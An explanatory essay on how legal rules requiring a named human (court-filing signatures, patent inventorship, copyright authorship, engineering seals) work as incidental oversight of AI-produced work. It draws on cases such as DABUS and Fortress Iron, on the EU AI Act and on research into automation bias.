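# Human authorship and signature requirements as an accidental form of AI oversight

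## What rules requiring a named human are, and when they could work as oversight of AI

Some legal documents have no effect until an identified person takes responsibility for them. An AI system can draft a motion for a US federal court in seconds, for example, but a person must sign it. Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires the signature of at least one attorney of record, or of the party if the party has no lawyer, and the court must strike an unsigned paper unless someone promptly fixes the omission. Richmond (2025), in *The Deceptively Simple Rule 11 Signature Requirement*, traces the practice to the English equity courts of Thomas More's time, so it was not designed with software in mind.

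Patent law, copyright registration and the licensing laws for engineers, accountants and doctors contain comparable requirements. All of these are *named-human rules*, meaning legal rules under which a document, right or decision has no effect unless an identified natural person is credited with the underlying work or takes responsibility for it. An AI system cannot be an attorney of record, an inventor or a licensed engineer, so each rule puts a person between the system's work and its legal effect. Governments therefore have a human checkpoint that they mostly did not intend to create. Its value depends on how carefully the person checks the work, which can range from reviewing every line to signing without reading it.

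### Contribution rules and certification rules

A *contribution rule* depends on what the person contributed to the work. Patent and copyright law both have such rules. A US patent application must name the inventor, meaning the person who formed a definite and permanent idea of the complete, working invention (called "conception"). Copyright requires a human author. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia upheld the Copyright Office's refusal to register a picture because the applicant, the computer scientist Stephen Thaler, had listed his software as its only author. Much of the court's reasoning concerned provisions of the copyright statute under which authors own property, die, leave heirs and sign transfers.

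Contribution rules exist to reward creators and to settle who owns what. The *Thaler* court described copyright as an incentive to make works that others could otherwise copy cheaply, and as a property right that belongs to the author from the moment of creation, so there must be someone to hold it. These rules are not meant to catch mistakes, as the patent statute shows. Section 115, as printed in GovInfo's *Title 35—Patents*, has inventors declare that they made or authorised the application and believe themselves to be original inventors of the claimed invention, but not that the invention is safe. If an inventor has died, or cannot be found after a diligent search, the applicant may file a substitute statement. A rule meant to make somebody check the invention would be unlikely to allow this.

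A *certification rule* makes the person vouch for the work, whoever or whatever produced it. A lawyer must make a reasonable inquiry into the law and facts before signing a court filing, and by signing certifies that, to the best of the lawyer's knowledge, the filing's legal and factual contentions have support. An engineer who seals a drawing vouches that they had responsible charge of it, meaning that they directly controlled and personally supervised the work.

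According to Richmond, the signature on court papers first served to make litigants hire counsel and to show that the papers were in proper form, and it did not come to mean that the claim had good grounds until the 1800s. In *The History and Purposes of Rule 11*, the judge Robert Carter explained the 1983 rewrite of the rule as part of an effort to reduce delay and expense and to limit a flood of litigation. Professional seals serve a different purpose. When a building fails, the people it injures want someone to hold liable, and the licensing board wants to know whose licence is at stake.

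Certification rules suit AI-drafted work better than contribution rules do, because the signer's duty is the same whether a human assistant or an AI wrote the first draft. Contribution rules give the applicant a reason to exaggerate the human's part. Wolters Kluwer's *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, a commentary on the ruling, predicts little practical effect because applicants can name the person who created, operated or used the AI as the nominal author.

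| Rule | Named person | What the name asserts | Who checks it | Penalty for falsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US patent application | The inventor | Belief that he or she is an original inventor of the claimed invention | Mostly rivals, in later disputes; the patent office generally accepts the declaration | For a wilful falsehood, a fine or up to five years in prison; the patent may become unenforceable |
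| US copyright registration | The author | That a human being created the work | The Copyright Office, largely from the applicant's own account | Refusal; a knowing falsehood can undo the registration |
| US federal court filing | An attorney of record, or a party without a lawyer | Legal and factual support and a proper purpose, after reasonable inquiry | The opposing side and the judge | At the judge's discretion: a fine, the opponent's fees, dismissal of the case |
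| Engineering plans | A licensed engineer | Responsible charge of the work | The licensing board, usually after a complaint | Discipline up to loss of the licence; civil liability |

Most of the checking in the table happens late, and a person with a grievance usually starts it. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *False Declaration Leads to Unenforceable Patent, Reinforces Importance of Accurate Inventorship Claims* describes a US International Trade Commission case in which a false inventor's declaration made a patent unenforceable, but the falsehood was discovered only after a dispute began. The Copyright Office examines applications before it registers works, but in Thaler's case it relied on his own statement that the machine had worked alone. An applicant who didn't mention the machine would have given the office much less information to judge by.

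The penalties are also milder than they look. An inventor can correct a mistaken declaration at any time, and the patent survives if the correction fixes the fault. Under the *Federal Rules of Civil Procedure* (2024), an opponent who wants a lawyer sanctioned must first give the lawyer 21 days to withdraw or correct the court filing, and any sanction is limited to what will deter a repetition.

### Four conditions of meaningful review

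A *nominal signatory* is a person whose name satisfies the rule but who has not reviewed the work. *Meaningful review* requires the person to look at the substance, be able to recognise errors, have the power to stop or change the work, and have a reason to do so. A signer who fails any one of these conditions will let errors through.

The conditions adapt a definition from *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024). Under that definition, a person overseeing an AI system is effective if and only if they have causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. Causal power is the ability to make a real difference to the system or its effects, which a broken stop button does not provide. Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation to see the risk and what would avert it. Self-control means being able to choose an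 action and carry it out, which includes being able to keep paying attention. Oversight fails this condition if, for example, watching a fleet of self-driving vehicles is so dull that any normal person's mind wanders. Fitting intentions means wanting to do the job properly.

Rule-makers cannot observe signers' intentions, but they can penalize false certificates and hope the penalty supplies the motive. This is why the test requires "a reason to" where Sterz and colleagues require an intention. They also treat effectiveness as a matter of degree, so knowledge that is sufficient in one setting may be too little in another. That seems right for signers too, since a two-page request for more time needs less scrutiny than the plans for a bridge.

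Later work has kept the list and paid more attention to the workplace. *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) points out that a threat from another person can destroy an overseer's self-control, because that person then steers the overseer's actions, and that poor working conditions can wear down motivation and attention. A junior lawyer whose supervisor wants a brief filed by five o'clock faces a milder form of these pressures. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adds principles of job design, on the grounds that people who find the role meaningful are more likely to bring the right intentions to it.

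In principle, the court signature does well on three of the conditions. A lawyer can refuse to sign, has the training to spot a bad argument, and faces sanctions for certifying one. The signature is weak on the condition that the signer actually looks at the filing. Richmond complains that lawyers too often sign by rote, on paper or electronically, without considering what the signature commits them to.

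AI has introduced a new kind of error that this old habit lets through. A *hallucinated citation* is a reference to a source or quotation that an AI system invented. It can look perfect on the page, but catching it takes little expertise, because a search of a legal database will show that the case does not exist. When one reaches a judge, the most likely explanation is that nobody checked. By contrast, a conscientious signer can study a structural calculation closely and still miss a wrong assumption in it.

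*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, even when the output is wrong. Sterz and colleagues, drawing on earlier psychology, note that the bias grows as the system becomes more reliable. If the output is nearly always right, it is rational to focus elsewhere, and a run of good results leads to "learned carelessness". So reviewers may check a better AI system less carefully. Still, the research Sterz and colleagues survey is mixed. Human operators caught machine errors in some studies, and it can help to have people practice on deliberately faulty output or think about a case before they see the machine's answer. Few signature rules require such measures.

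### Being accountable for work and having examined it

The law can hold a person responsible for a document they never checked. In a 1986 case, Business Guides, a publisher of trade directories that planted small errors in its listings to catch copyists, sued a one-man competitor, Chromatic. It sought an emergency order on the ground that ten of these "seeds" had turned up in Chromatic's directory. A lawyer and the president of Business Guides both signed the application. The judge's law clerk then spent an hour phoning the businesses concerned and found that nine of the ten listings contained no error. A Business Guides employee had compiled the list by comparing the directory with customers' questionnaires, and had assumed the questionnaires were right.

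The trial court dismissed the suit and ordered the company to pay $13,865.66. In *Business Guides v. Chromatic Communications Enterprises* (1991), which Justia reproduces, the Supreme Court upheld the sanction and wrote that signing "denotes merit". The Court thought a judge may reasonably give a signed statement extra weight because the signer risks a penalty if it proves baseless. The rule worked as accountability, since the court knew whom to punish, but it failed completely as review, because two people had signed and a clerk still had to do the checking by telephone.

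Courts regard the duty behind the signature as *non-delegable*, meaning that the signer cannot pass it to an assistant or a tool. Richmond quotes the Supreme Court's view that the signer vouches for having "personally" applied his own judgement. Yet the rule's wording has become slightly less explicit about examination. In the version at issue in *Business Guides*, the signature certified that the signer "has read" the paper. The current text drops those words but still requires an inquiry, and it is hard to see how anyone could make that inquiry without reading the paper.

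Sterz and colleagues define moral responsibility as requiring power, knowledge and self-control, and they consider a responsible person who also has fitting intentions an effective overseer. They warn against applying their definition directly to law. Signature rules make the signer answerable first, in the hope that knowledge and attention will follow. Sometimes they will, because people who expect to explain themselves tend to take more care. But an overseer who must file a report after every override may leave a bad output alone if they doubt that their explanation will sound good enough.

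### Rules written to put people over automated decisions

Some provisions of European law aim directly at human control. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The article, reprinted in Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making*, has exceptions, including one for decisions necessary for a contract.

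*Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, by Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), says that a person who routinely applies machine-made profiles without influencing the result does not count as human involvement under Article 22. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. The UK has since replaced Article 22 with its own provisions, which write this idea into the statute. Under the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Art. 22A GDPR Automated processing and significant decisions*, a decision is solely automated if it involves "no meaningful human involvement".

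Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design and supply high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop it safely. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the text as it stood on 27 July 2026. The article also explicitly requires that overseers be able to stay aware of automation bias. For remote biometric identification, the user may not act on a match until two competent people have separately verified it, although EU or national law can waive the second check in policing, migration, border control and asylum.

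High-risk uses include parts of education, public administration, hiring, credit scoring and medicine, according to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025). These duties do not apply until 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in products under the EU safety laws in Annex I, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*. The signature rules are already in force, though they were not written to oversee AI.

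The European provisions are strong on the conditions where signature law is weak. They address competence and authority in some detail and make some attempt to address attention, but they do much less to give the overseer a personal reason to stop a bad decision. Article 14 puts its duties on companies and attaches no personal penalty to an employee who approves an output without scrutiny, while a lawyer who signs a worthless brief can be penalized personally.

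Awareness of a bias is also a weak remedy for it. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) foresee trouble in enforcing the awareness requirement. They also conclude that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address the causes of over-reliance, which lie partly in a system's design and partly in the setting where people use it. Much will depend on what regulators accept as proof of compliance. *How to Test for Compliance* describes options ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether overseers catch errors. A company could pass a checklist even if its reviewers catch nothing. A practitioner in *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, complains that too many people treat a human in the loop as a panacea.

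### Contracts that need no human at each step

Commercial law shows that a legal system need not require a person's involvement at the moment of action. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act covers *electronic agents*, programs that act for someone without that person's attention at each step. Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI* reports that the District of Columbia and every US state except New York have adopted the Act. Section 14 of the Massachusetts version, on the Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 14* page, allows two such programs to form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did or the terms they reached. Lawyers now apply the Act to AI agents that shop and negotiate.

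When a program makes a contract, the person or company using it is still bound. The law treats the program as their tool and finds the necessary intention in the programming and use of the machine. Legal responsibility for an automated act therefore doesn't depend on a signature each time, so a rule that requires one should achieve something more, such as ensuring that a person actually looks at the work.

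The Act also protects people from their mistakes without requiring a human to review every transaction. An individual who makes an error while dealing with another party's program can get out of the contract if the program gave no chance to prevent or correct the error. The individual must also notify the other party promptly, return anything received and not have benefited from it. This gives companies a reason to add a confirmation screen. The Act does not cover wills.

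## Patents: naming a human inventor

Two programs can form a binding contract, but a US patent application must name a human inventor. A patent lets its owner stop others from making, using or selling an invention, usually until 20 years after filing. The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) rarely checks whether the application names the right person, and the issue usually comes up only when the owner sues someone for infringement.

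### From the application form to the courtroom

An applicant begins with an application data sheet, a form that lists the inventors. Each inventor then signs the declaration of original inventorship. They state what they invented in the application's *claims*, the numbered sentences that define what the patent covers. A joint inventor need only have contributed to one claim. Companies often apply in their own name after the inventors assign them the rights, but must still list the inventors.

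The person who files the papers, typically a patent attorney, also vouches for them. In *Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions*, the USPTO (2024) noted that the filer's duty of reasonable inquiry is the same one Rule 11 imposes for court papers. It suggested that attorneys ask inventors whether and how they used AI. It also reminded applicants of their duty to disclose damaging information, such as evidence that an AI system made a named inventor's supposed contribution. The Office has since withdrawn this guidance, but both duties come from regulations separate from it. False signatures on some trademark filings show that filers do not always take such certifications seriously. The Office also acknowledged that patent applicants rarely need to submit anything about inventorship.

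A patent examiner compares the claims with earlier technology and checks that the description would let a skilled reader make the invention, but rarely considers who thought of it. Under the USPTO's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025), which replaced the 2024 guidance, the Office generally presumes that the people listed are the actual inventors. Examiners reject applications that list an AI system as an inventor. They can also demand information if they have a reasonable basis for doubting that a named person contributed enough, but an application that never mentions AI will seldom give them that basis.

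After the Office grants a patent, usually no one looks closely at the named inventors until the owner sues a competitor for infringement. The competitor wants to invalidate the patent and can search for grounds through discovery, the compulsory exchange of documents and testimony before trial. It can read laboratory notebooks and emails and question the inventors under oath. It must then prove invalidity by clear and convincing evidence, a heavier burden than in most civil disputes. Owners sue on only a small fraction of patents, so most never receive this scrutiny.

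### The DABUS cases

Stephen Thaler, who also lost the copyright case over his machine's picture, has challenged the human-inventor rule in several countries. He named the inventor as DABUS, his name for an AI system, short for Device for the Autonomous Bootstrapping of Unified Sentience. In July 2019 he filed two US applications, for a "Fractal Container" and a "Neural Flame". Where the form asked for the inventor's last name, he wrote that artificial intelligence had generated the invention. He signed the inventor's statement on the machine's behalf and attached a document meant to assign its rights to himself. He said he had contributed nothing to the conception of either invention.

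The Office treated the applications as incomplete. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), the Federal Circuit, the national appeals court for patent cases, agreed. The wording of the statute was enough to decide the case. It defines an inventor as an "individual", which ordinarily means a human being, and requires each inventor to swear to a belief about "himself or herself", not "itself". Thaler argued that patents on AI-made inventions would encourage innovation and public disclosure, but the judges called this argument speculative. They did not decide whether people who invent with AI's help can get patents.

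The UK Supreme Court reached the same result in *Thaler v Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks* (2023). As a fallback, Thaler argued that he owned what the machine invented because he owned the machine, much as a farmer who owns a cow owns its calf. The court answered that this doctrine concerns tangible property, and an invention is not tangible.

Japan's Intellectual Property High Court held in January 2025 that only inventions made by natural persons qualify for patents. SOFTIC, a Japanese centre for software law, reports that the Supreme Court dismissed Thaler's appeal on March 4, 2026, making the judgment final. The High Court had left any change to legislators and, according to AIPPI's *AI as an Inventor of Patents?*, urged them to consider Japan's industrial development and consistency with other countries.

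None of these rulings established whether DABUS had invented anything. The US patent office did not dispute Thaler's account in court, and the British office could not challenge it. Lord Kitchin wrote in the UK judgment, as quoted by Keystone Law, that the outcome "might well have been different" if Thaler had claimed to be the inventor and to have used DABUS as a highly sophisticated tool. Thaler could have made that claim about the same machine and container.

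### How Germany accepted a person who prompted the AI

In Germany, Thaler did change his description of his own part, and it worked. His October 2019 application there was for a food or drink container whose wall has fractal bumps and hollows. He gave the courts four versions of the inventor's entry. In *DABUS* (2024), the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, refused three and accepted one.

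| Thaler's request | Ruling |
|---|---|
| DABUS as inventor, "c/o" Thaler | Refused: only a natural person can be an inventor |
| No inventor at all | Refused: the law requires one even when AI found the invention |
| Thaler as inventor, with a statement in the description that DABUS created the invention | Refused: the statement casts doubt on whether Thaler is the inventor |
| Thaler as inventor, "who prompted" DABUS to generate the invention | Accepted: DABUS appears only as a means that Thaler used |

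The last two versions describe the same events and both disclose the AI, but only the accepted one makes clear that the human claims to be the inventor. The court considered the extra words about DABUS legally irrelevant and not a reason to reject the application.

The court required only that a person who uses AI make a contribution that significantly influenced the overall success. The contribution need not be inventive in itself, but it falls short if it made no real difference to the solution or if the person was only following someone else's instructions. The judges left open whether owning the system, training it specially, starting the search or selecting among its results would be enough. They also thought that, on current scientific knowledge, no system searches for technical solutions without any human preparation or influence. If that is right, an applicant can always find somebody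 to name truthfully.

That premise may stay true for a long time, since someone always starts the program. But if starting the program is enough, the inventor's name will be weaker evidence of who did the work as AI systems become more capable. In *You can file patent applications on AI-assisted inventions*, an interview with the patent attorney Malte Köllner, the trade publication JUVE Patent describes the ruling as a back door for registering AI-based inventions. The ruling required the Office to accept Thaler's entry as inventor, but it did not give him a patent. He had not yet requested the examination that decides whether the container deserves one.

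The USPTO might well accept an American applicant who had merely prompted an AI as the inventor, because it presumes that the person named is the actual inventor. The legal test for inventorship would matter in court. Under US law, a sole inventor must have conceived the whole invention, and significant influence on the result is not enough.

### Conception and the two sets of guidance

To conceive an invention, the inventor must form in their own mind a definite and permanent idea of it as people will later use it. As the USPTO explained in 2025, the inventor needs a particular solution to the problem, "not just a general goal or research plan". They must know every limitation, or required element, of the claim. The idea must be clear enough that a person of ordinary skill could carry it out without extensive research or experimentation. The inventor must also be able to describe the idea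 in detail, because otherwise they could not later prove that they had it.

Courts use a second test when several people each supply part of an invention. Under *Pannu v. Iolab* (Federal Circuit, 1998), each joint inventor must contribute significantly to conceiving the invention or reducing it to practice, which means getting it to work. The contribution must not be insignificant when measured against the whole invention, and it must go beyond explaining well-known ideas to the real inventors.

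In February 2024 the USPTO applied these Pannu factors to a person working alone with AI. It accepted that an AI system might perform acts that would make a human an inventor, so it asked whether the person had contributed enough. Someone who only posed a problem might not qualify, but designing a prompt to draw out a particular solution could count. Owning or overseeing the system was not enough. At least one human had to contribute significantly to each claim, and examiners were supposed to reject a claim if the evidence showed that no human had done so.

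The Office rescinded all of this in November 2025. It reasoned that the Pannu factors decide which of several people are joint inventors, and an AI system is not a person, so the factors do not apply when only one human is involved. It now regards AI systems as instruments, comparable to laboratory equipment or research databases. They can supply ideas, but the inventor is the human who conceived the invention under the ordinary test.

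On a literal reading, the new guidance is stricter for a person working alone, who must have the whole idea and not just a significant share of it. In practice it is probably easier on applicants. If the AI is an instrument, it's natural to credit its user with what it produces. Examiners also no longer have the 2024 list of situations in which a human's contribution might be too small. The Office already applied the presumption in favour of the named inventors in 2024. Neither the 2024 guidance nor the new guidance binds the courts.

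In comparing AI to instruments, the Office has not explained what happens when an instrument produces a complete invention. The Office relies on old cases that let inventors draw on other people's ideas, including an 1853 Supreme Court decision that Samuel Morse was no less an inventor for having consulted experts. But if those experts had given Morse a complete telegraph, they would have been the inventors.

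### Who invents a protein that an AI designs?

Suppose a biologist picks a target, such as a protein involved in inflammation, and asks a general-purpose AI model to design a new protein that binds to it. The model returns 100 designs. She has all of them made and tested, and 11 bind. Her employer then applies for a patent whose first claim covers the exact sequence of design 37, and names her as the inventor.

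When she typed the request, she had a goal but had not conceived design 37. She could not have described a single amino acid in the protein. Her case for inventorship would be stronger if she had specified which part of the target the protein should bind and what shape should bind it. She would then have supplied part of the idea, though still not the sequence in the claim.

A person who sees an AI's design on her screen can recite every limitation of the claim, but that does not make her the inventor, just as reading a colleague's notebook would not. Courts do require somebody to recognise an invention, because an accidental creation that nobody notices does not count as conception, but recognition alone may not be enough. In 2024 the USPTO took the view that someone who merely recognises an AI's output as an invention is not necessarily its inventor, particularly if the output's usefulness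 would be apparent to anyone of ordinary skill. The 2025 guidance does not address the point.

The biologist's best argument is that she conceived a working binder at the bench. In unpredictable fields such as chemistry, courts sometimes hold that an inventor conceives a compound only when a successful experiment produces it, because until then nobody could reasonably expect to get it. This is the doctrine of simultaneous conception and reduction to practice. At a success rate of 11%, design 37 was closer to a guess than to a definite idea until it bound. In 2024 the Office accepted that a successful experiment on an AI's output might qualify someone as an inventor in certain situations.

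The weakness in this argument is that carrying out another person's conception does not make someone an inventor. She would answer that the model is an instrument, not another person. A court could rule either way. Her position would also weaken as the models improve. If 95 of the 100 designs bound, the tests would mostly confirm the model's predictions.

Nobody else has an obviously better claim. The Office suggested in 2024 that people who build or train an AI system to solve a specific problem could be inventors of what it finds, but the engineers behind a general-purpose model were not working on this target. Thaler likewise wrote that DABUS had been trained only in general knowledge, in a statement quoted in *Stephen Thaler v The Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks*, a later High Court judgment in his British litigation.

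The employer could protect itself by adding claims with a clearer human origin. If the biologist worked out that the protein could treat a particular disease at a particular dose, she conceived that treatment even if she did not conceive the protein itself. The Office is unlikely to raise the question, because it would presume that she invented design 37 as well.

### Fortress Iron and the inventor nobody could find

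A case about garden railings shows how serious it can be to list the wrong inventors. In 2013 Matthew Sherstad, the owner of Fortress Iron, had an idea for a vertical cable railing that customers could buy as a pre-assembled panel. An employee, Kevin Burt, sketched it, but the cables on the prototype rotated when tightened. Two employees of a Chinese quality-control company, Hua-Ping Huang and Alfonso Lin, suggested changes that went into the final design. Fortress obtained two patents that named only Sherstad and Burt as inventors.

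Fortress sued a competitor, Digger Specialties, in January 2021. During the lawsuit Digger learned what Huang and Lin had done, and Fortress agreed that both were coinventors. Fortress found Lin and added him as an inventor. Huang had left his job in 2016 without giving contact details, so Fortress asked the court to add him in his absence.

Under the statute, an error in a patent's list of inventors does not invalidate the patent if the owner can correct it, but a court may order the correction only after notice and a hearing for "all parties concerned". In *Fortress Iron, LP v. Digger Specialties, Inc* (2026), the Federal Circuit held that Huang was one of those parties. The patents could not be corrected without him, so both were invalid. Fortress argued that naming one true inventor should be enough. The court wrote that "'Whoever' does not mean less than all" and held that a patent must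 name every inventor.

Fortress Iron complained in its *Petition for Panel Rehearing and Rehearing En Banc* (2026) that the ruling gives each contributor a "kill switch" over a patent, even after the contributor has signed away all rights to it. It said an inventor who moved to a competitor could destroy the former employer's patent by objecting to being named. Fortress also disclosed that it had found Huang after the decision and asked the USPTO to add him. The court refused to rehear the case, according to Fed Circuit Blog's *Recent En Banc Activity* (2026).

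The dispute did not involve AI, but lawyers quickly saw its relevance to AI. Crowell & Moring's *Who Invented That?* (2026), a note to the law firm's clients, raises the possibility that discovery in a lawsuit will show that an AI system conceived a patented invention entirely on its own. Fortress could have saved its patents by finding Huang sooner, but the owner of an AI-conceived invention would have nobody to find, because the law does not allow an AI to be listed as an inventor and no human would qualify.

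It is less clear how much of the patent would be invalid. If an AI system conceived every claim, the patent names people who are not inventors and no one can be named in their place, so under the reasoning in *Fortress Iron* the whole patent should be invalid. The biologist's patent is a harder case because she conceived the treatment, so she is correctly named, and no other human inventor is missing. A court might therefore invalidate only the claim to design 37, which would fit the USPTO's 2024 position that applicants must cancel or amend a claim to which no human contributed significantly. To invalidate the whole patent, a challenger would have to persuade the court that one claim without a human inventor makes the entire list of inventors wrong in a way that cannot be corrected. No court appears to have ruled on this yet, or to have invalidated a patent because an AI system conceived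 one of its claims.

### Does the rule reward false naming?

Ryan Abbott, the law professor who argued Thaler's appeal in the Federal Circuit, objects that refusing to recognise AI inventors encourages people to take credit for what machines invent. Thaler told the American, British and Japanese patent offices that a machine, DABUS, had invented his container, and they rejected his applications. If he had named himself as the inventor in the US and not mentioned DABUS, the USPTO would have presumed that he was the inventor.

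German applicants must be truthful, and Thaler argued before the Federal Court of Justice that the law asked too much of them. The court replied that applicants can truthfully name a human even if they believe AI made the main contribution, since some human's contribution will also count. This reasoning works only where the standard for inventorship is low. An American who merely set the target must be able to swear that they believe they invented the protein.

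The American answer to Abbott is that falsely naming an inventor is risky. Discovery exposed the missing inventors in *Fortress Iron*, and it could expose an AI system's role more easily, because prompts and outputs are often saved with dates. Crowell & Moring advises companies accused of infringement to ask for those records. An owner who loses on inventorship may lose the patent, and an inventor who knowingly signed a false declaration has committed a crime.

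This is a serious deterrent for a patent on a successful drug, which competitors have a strong reason to challenge. It is much weaker for the many patents that owners use to negotiate licence fees or discourage rivals but never take to court. Fortress sued nearly eight years after Sherstad had his idea, and without the lawsuit the omission might never have been discovered. A human left off a patent has a reason to complain, because each coinventor owns a share of it by default, but an AI system has no such stake. The owner may also have deleted the chat logs long before anyone asks for them.

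Because the conception test is vague, people can also overstate their part without lying. A biologist who sincerely believes that choosing a target and testing the results amounts to inventing has not lied, even if a court later disagrees. Nobody knows how many applicants overstate their part, since a successful overstatement looks like any other application. Still, Abbott's objection seems right about most patents, and the threat of discovery weakens it mainly for the few that are valuable.

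A company can also avoid the question by not applying for a patent. Trade secret law protects commercially valuable information for as long as the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it confidential, and it doesn't require anyone to name an inventor or sign an oath. Secrecy suits a manufacturing process that an AI system worked out and outsiders never see. It suits design 37 less well, because a competitor could buy the finished drug, determine its sequence and lawfully copy it. Secrecy also deprives the public of the description a patent owner has to publish, and Thaler cited this loss as part of his argument for allowing AI inventors.

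### Keeping a record of the human part

In practice, the rule means more record-keeping for companies that do want patents. Crowell & Moring recommend carefully documenting human contributions as they happen, seeking claims that each reflect human invention, and considering an audit of older patents where AI played a part. The biologist would save her prompts and record why she chose one binding site over another and any changes she made to the model's design.

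Some of this makes her more familiar with the work, since she can't describe every limitation of a claim without reading it. But the record exists to show that she contributed, and her employer would like the contribution to look large. The rule doesn't require her to search for mistakes, and it gives her no reason to hold back the application if she finds one. Her notes could be complete even if design 37 provokes a dangerous immune reaction. The patent examiner probably wouldn't notice the reaction either, because examiners don't run safety trials. A patent doesn't give anyone permission to sell a medicine, so the drug regulator is left to judge the medicine's safety and will want trial results whoever designed the protein.

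## Copyright: registering a work that needs a human author

An author owns the US copyright in a story or picture from the moment of creating it, without having to apply, whereas an inventor has no patent to enforce until the patent office grants one. Authors register their works with the US Copyright Office so they can enforce their copyright. American authors generally can't sue for infringement without a registration certificate. The certificate also creates a legal presumption that the copyright is valid and that the facts on the certificate, including the author's name, are true. An author who registered before the copying began can usually claim statutory damages too, which require no proof of loss.

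### From the form to the certificate

The applicant names the author and the owner, describes what the author created and sends in a copy of the work. The named author need not be a person. When employees create something as part of their job, the law treats the employer as the author, so a film studio's registration may not identify anybody who worked on the film. A human must still have created the work, but the rule on who must be named is looser than in patent law, where Fortress Iron lost two patents because they left out one inventor.

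Under guidance from March 2023, applicants must also disclose AI-generated material if the work contains more than a trivial amount. In a letter to Congress, the US Copyright Office (2024) explained that AI material meets this threshold if it would be copyrightable on its own had a human made it. An original paragraph probably would be, but a corrected comma would not. The applicant then *disclaims* this material (excludes it from the claim), which can take just a few words, and briefly states what the human contributed.

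The examiner mostly has to take the applicant's word. In *Defendants’ Response to Plaintiff’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), a brief in a Colorado lawsuit, the Copyright Office explained that it relies on the application and any correspondence with the applicant. It examines about half a million applications a year. An examiner who has doubts can write to ask how the applicant made the work, but the picture itself may not raise any. Applicants who are refused can ask the Office twice to reconsider and then go to court.

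A false statement matters mainly if the owner later sues. A registration is no use in court if the applicant knowingly gave inaccurate information that would have led the Office to refuse it. In *Oliver v. Meow Wolf* (2023), a federal court in New Mexico invalidated a registration because the claimant had knowingly failed to exclude material that someone else created. Honest mistakes don't invalidate a registration, and the Supreme Court held in *Unicolors v. H&M* (2022) that this includes mistakes about the law. This protects an applicant who sincerely misjudges how much AI use is too much. The criminal fine for a knowing falsehood is at most $2,500. Because copyright doesn't depend on registration, an owner whose registration is invalidated still has the rights in whatever a human created and can usually apply again.

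### What *Thaler v. Perlmutter* decided

Stephen Thaler, the applicant in the DABUS patent cases, was as candid with the Copyright Office as he had been with the patent offices. Where the form asked what the author had created, he wrote "2-D artwork, Created autonomously by machine". In both requests for reconsideration, he conceded that the picture lacked traditional human authorship. He didn't argue that he had instructed and directed the AI until he reached the federal district court, where the judge held that he had raised this too late.

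That left the D.C. Circuit to decide only whether a machine can be an author. It held that the Copyright Act requires a human being to author every eligible work "in the first instance". The judges relied on the statute's history as well as its wording. The Copyright Office had written a requirement of human origin into its manual in 1973, three years before Congress passed the Act. In 1978, a commission that Congress had set up to study the new technology concluded that a computer, like a camera or a typewriter, is an "inert instrument" that does only what it is directed to do. That description fits poorly with software that supplies faces and lighting nobody asked for, but it is still good evidence of what Congress meant by "author" in 1976.

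The judges did not decide whether the Constitution also requires a human author, so it remains unsettled whether Congress could drop the rule. They also did not decide whether Thaler might be the author because he built and used the machine, or say how much a person must contribute. They remarked that the author must be "the person who created, operated, or used artificial intelligence", which, read literally, would cover almost anyone who types a prompt. But they also said that disputes over how much a person contributed were irrelevant in this case, because the applicant had claimed no human contribution.

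Abbott's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* asked the Supreme Court to decide whether an AI system's output can be copyrighted without a direct, traditional contribution from a human author. On March 2, 2026, the Court declined to hear the case, according to The Fashion Law's *A Running List of U.S. Copyright Decisions on AI Works* (2026). The refusal is not a ruling on the merits, so other appeals courts could in theory disagree with the D.C. Circuit, although those that have considered cases about a monkey's photographs and a wildflower garden have also leaned towards requiring a human author.

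### Why a prompt is not enough

Few applicants are as forthright as Thaler. Most name a person as the author, so the Office has to decide what that person contributed. It concluded in its January 2025 report on copyrightability that AI output is protected only where a human has determined "sufficient expressive elements" (US Copyright Office, *Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report*, 2025). Prompts alone do not meet this standard "given current generally available technology" (quoted in IPWatchdog, *Part Two*, 2025).

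The argument starts from the old rule that copyright protects the expression of an idea, not the idea itself. If someone asks for a poem about copyright law in the style of Shakespeare, the machine chooses the rhymes, the words in each line and the structure. The Office compares the user to a patron who commissions a painting. In similar cases long before AI, courts held that a woman who told programmers what her employer's software should do was not its author, but that a man who assembled a series of maps and gave a printer specific, detailed instructions could be the author of the composite map, because the printer only carried them out.

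The Copyright Office illustrated the point with AI-generated images. The Copyright Alliance's *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report; Part 2* describes an image of a cat. The AI system chose the cat's breed, colouring and pose, and added an incongruous human hand. The Office's Colorado brief cites a prompt for a happy white bunny with low ears. The image generator Midjourney returned four quite different bunnies. Several had high ears, and at least one looked unhappy.

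In the Copyright Office's view, prompting an AI system repeatedly does not make the user the author of its output, just as a collector who turns down several versions of a commissioned painting does not become the painter. The Supreme Court ruled in 1991 that hard work does not earn a copyright. A user can still get protection by uploading a drawing that remains recognisable in the output, arranging AI-generated pieces creatively, or modifying them enough that the changes are original in themselves. The copyright then covers only the human part.

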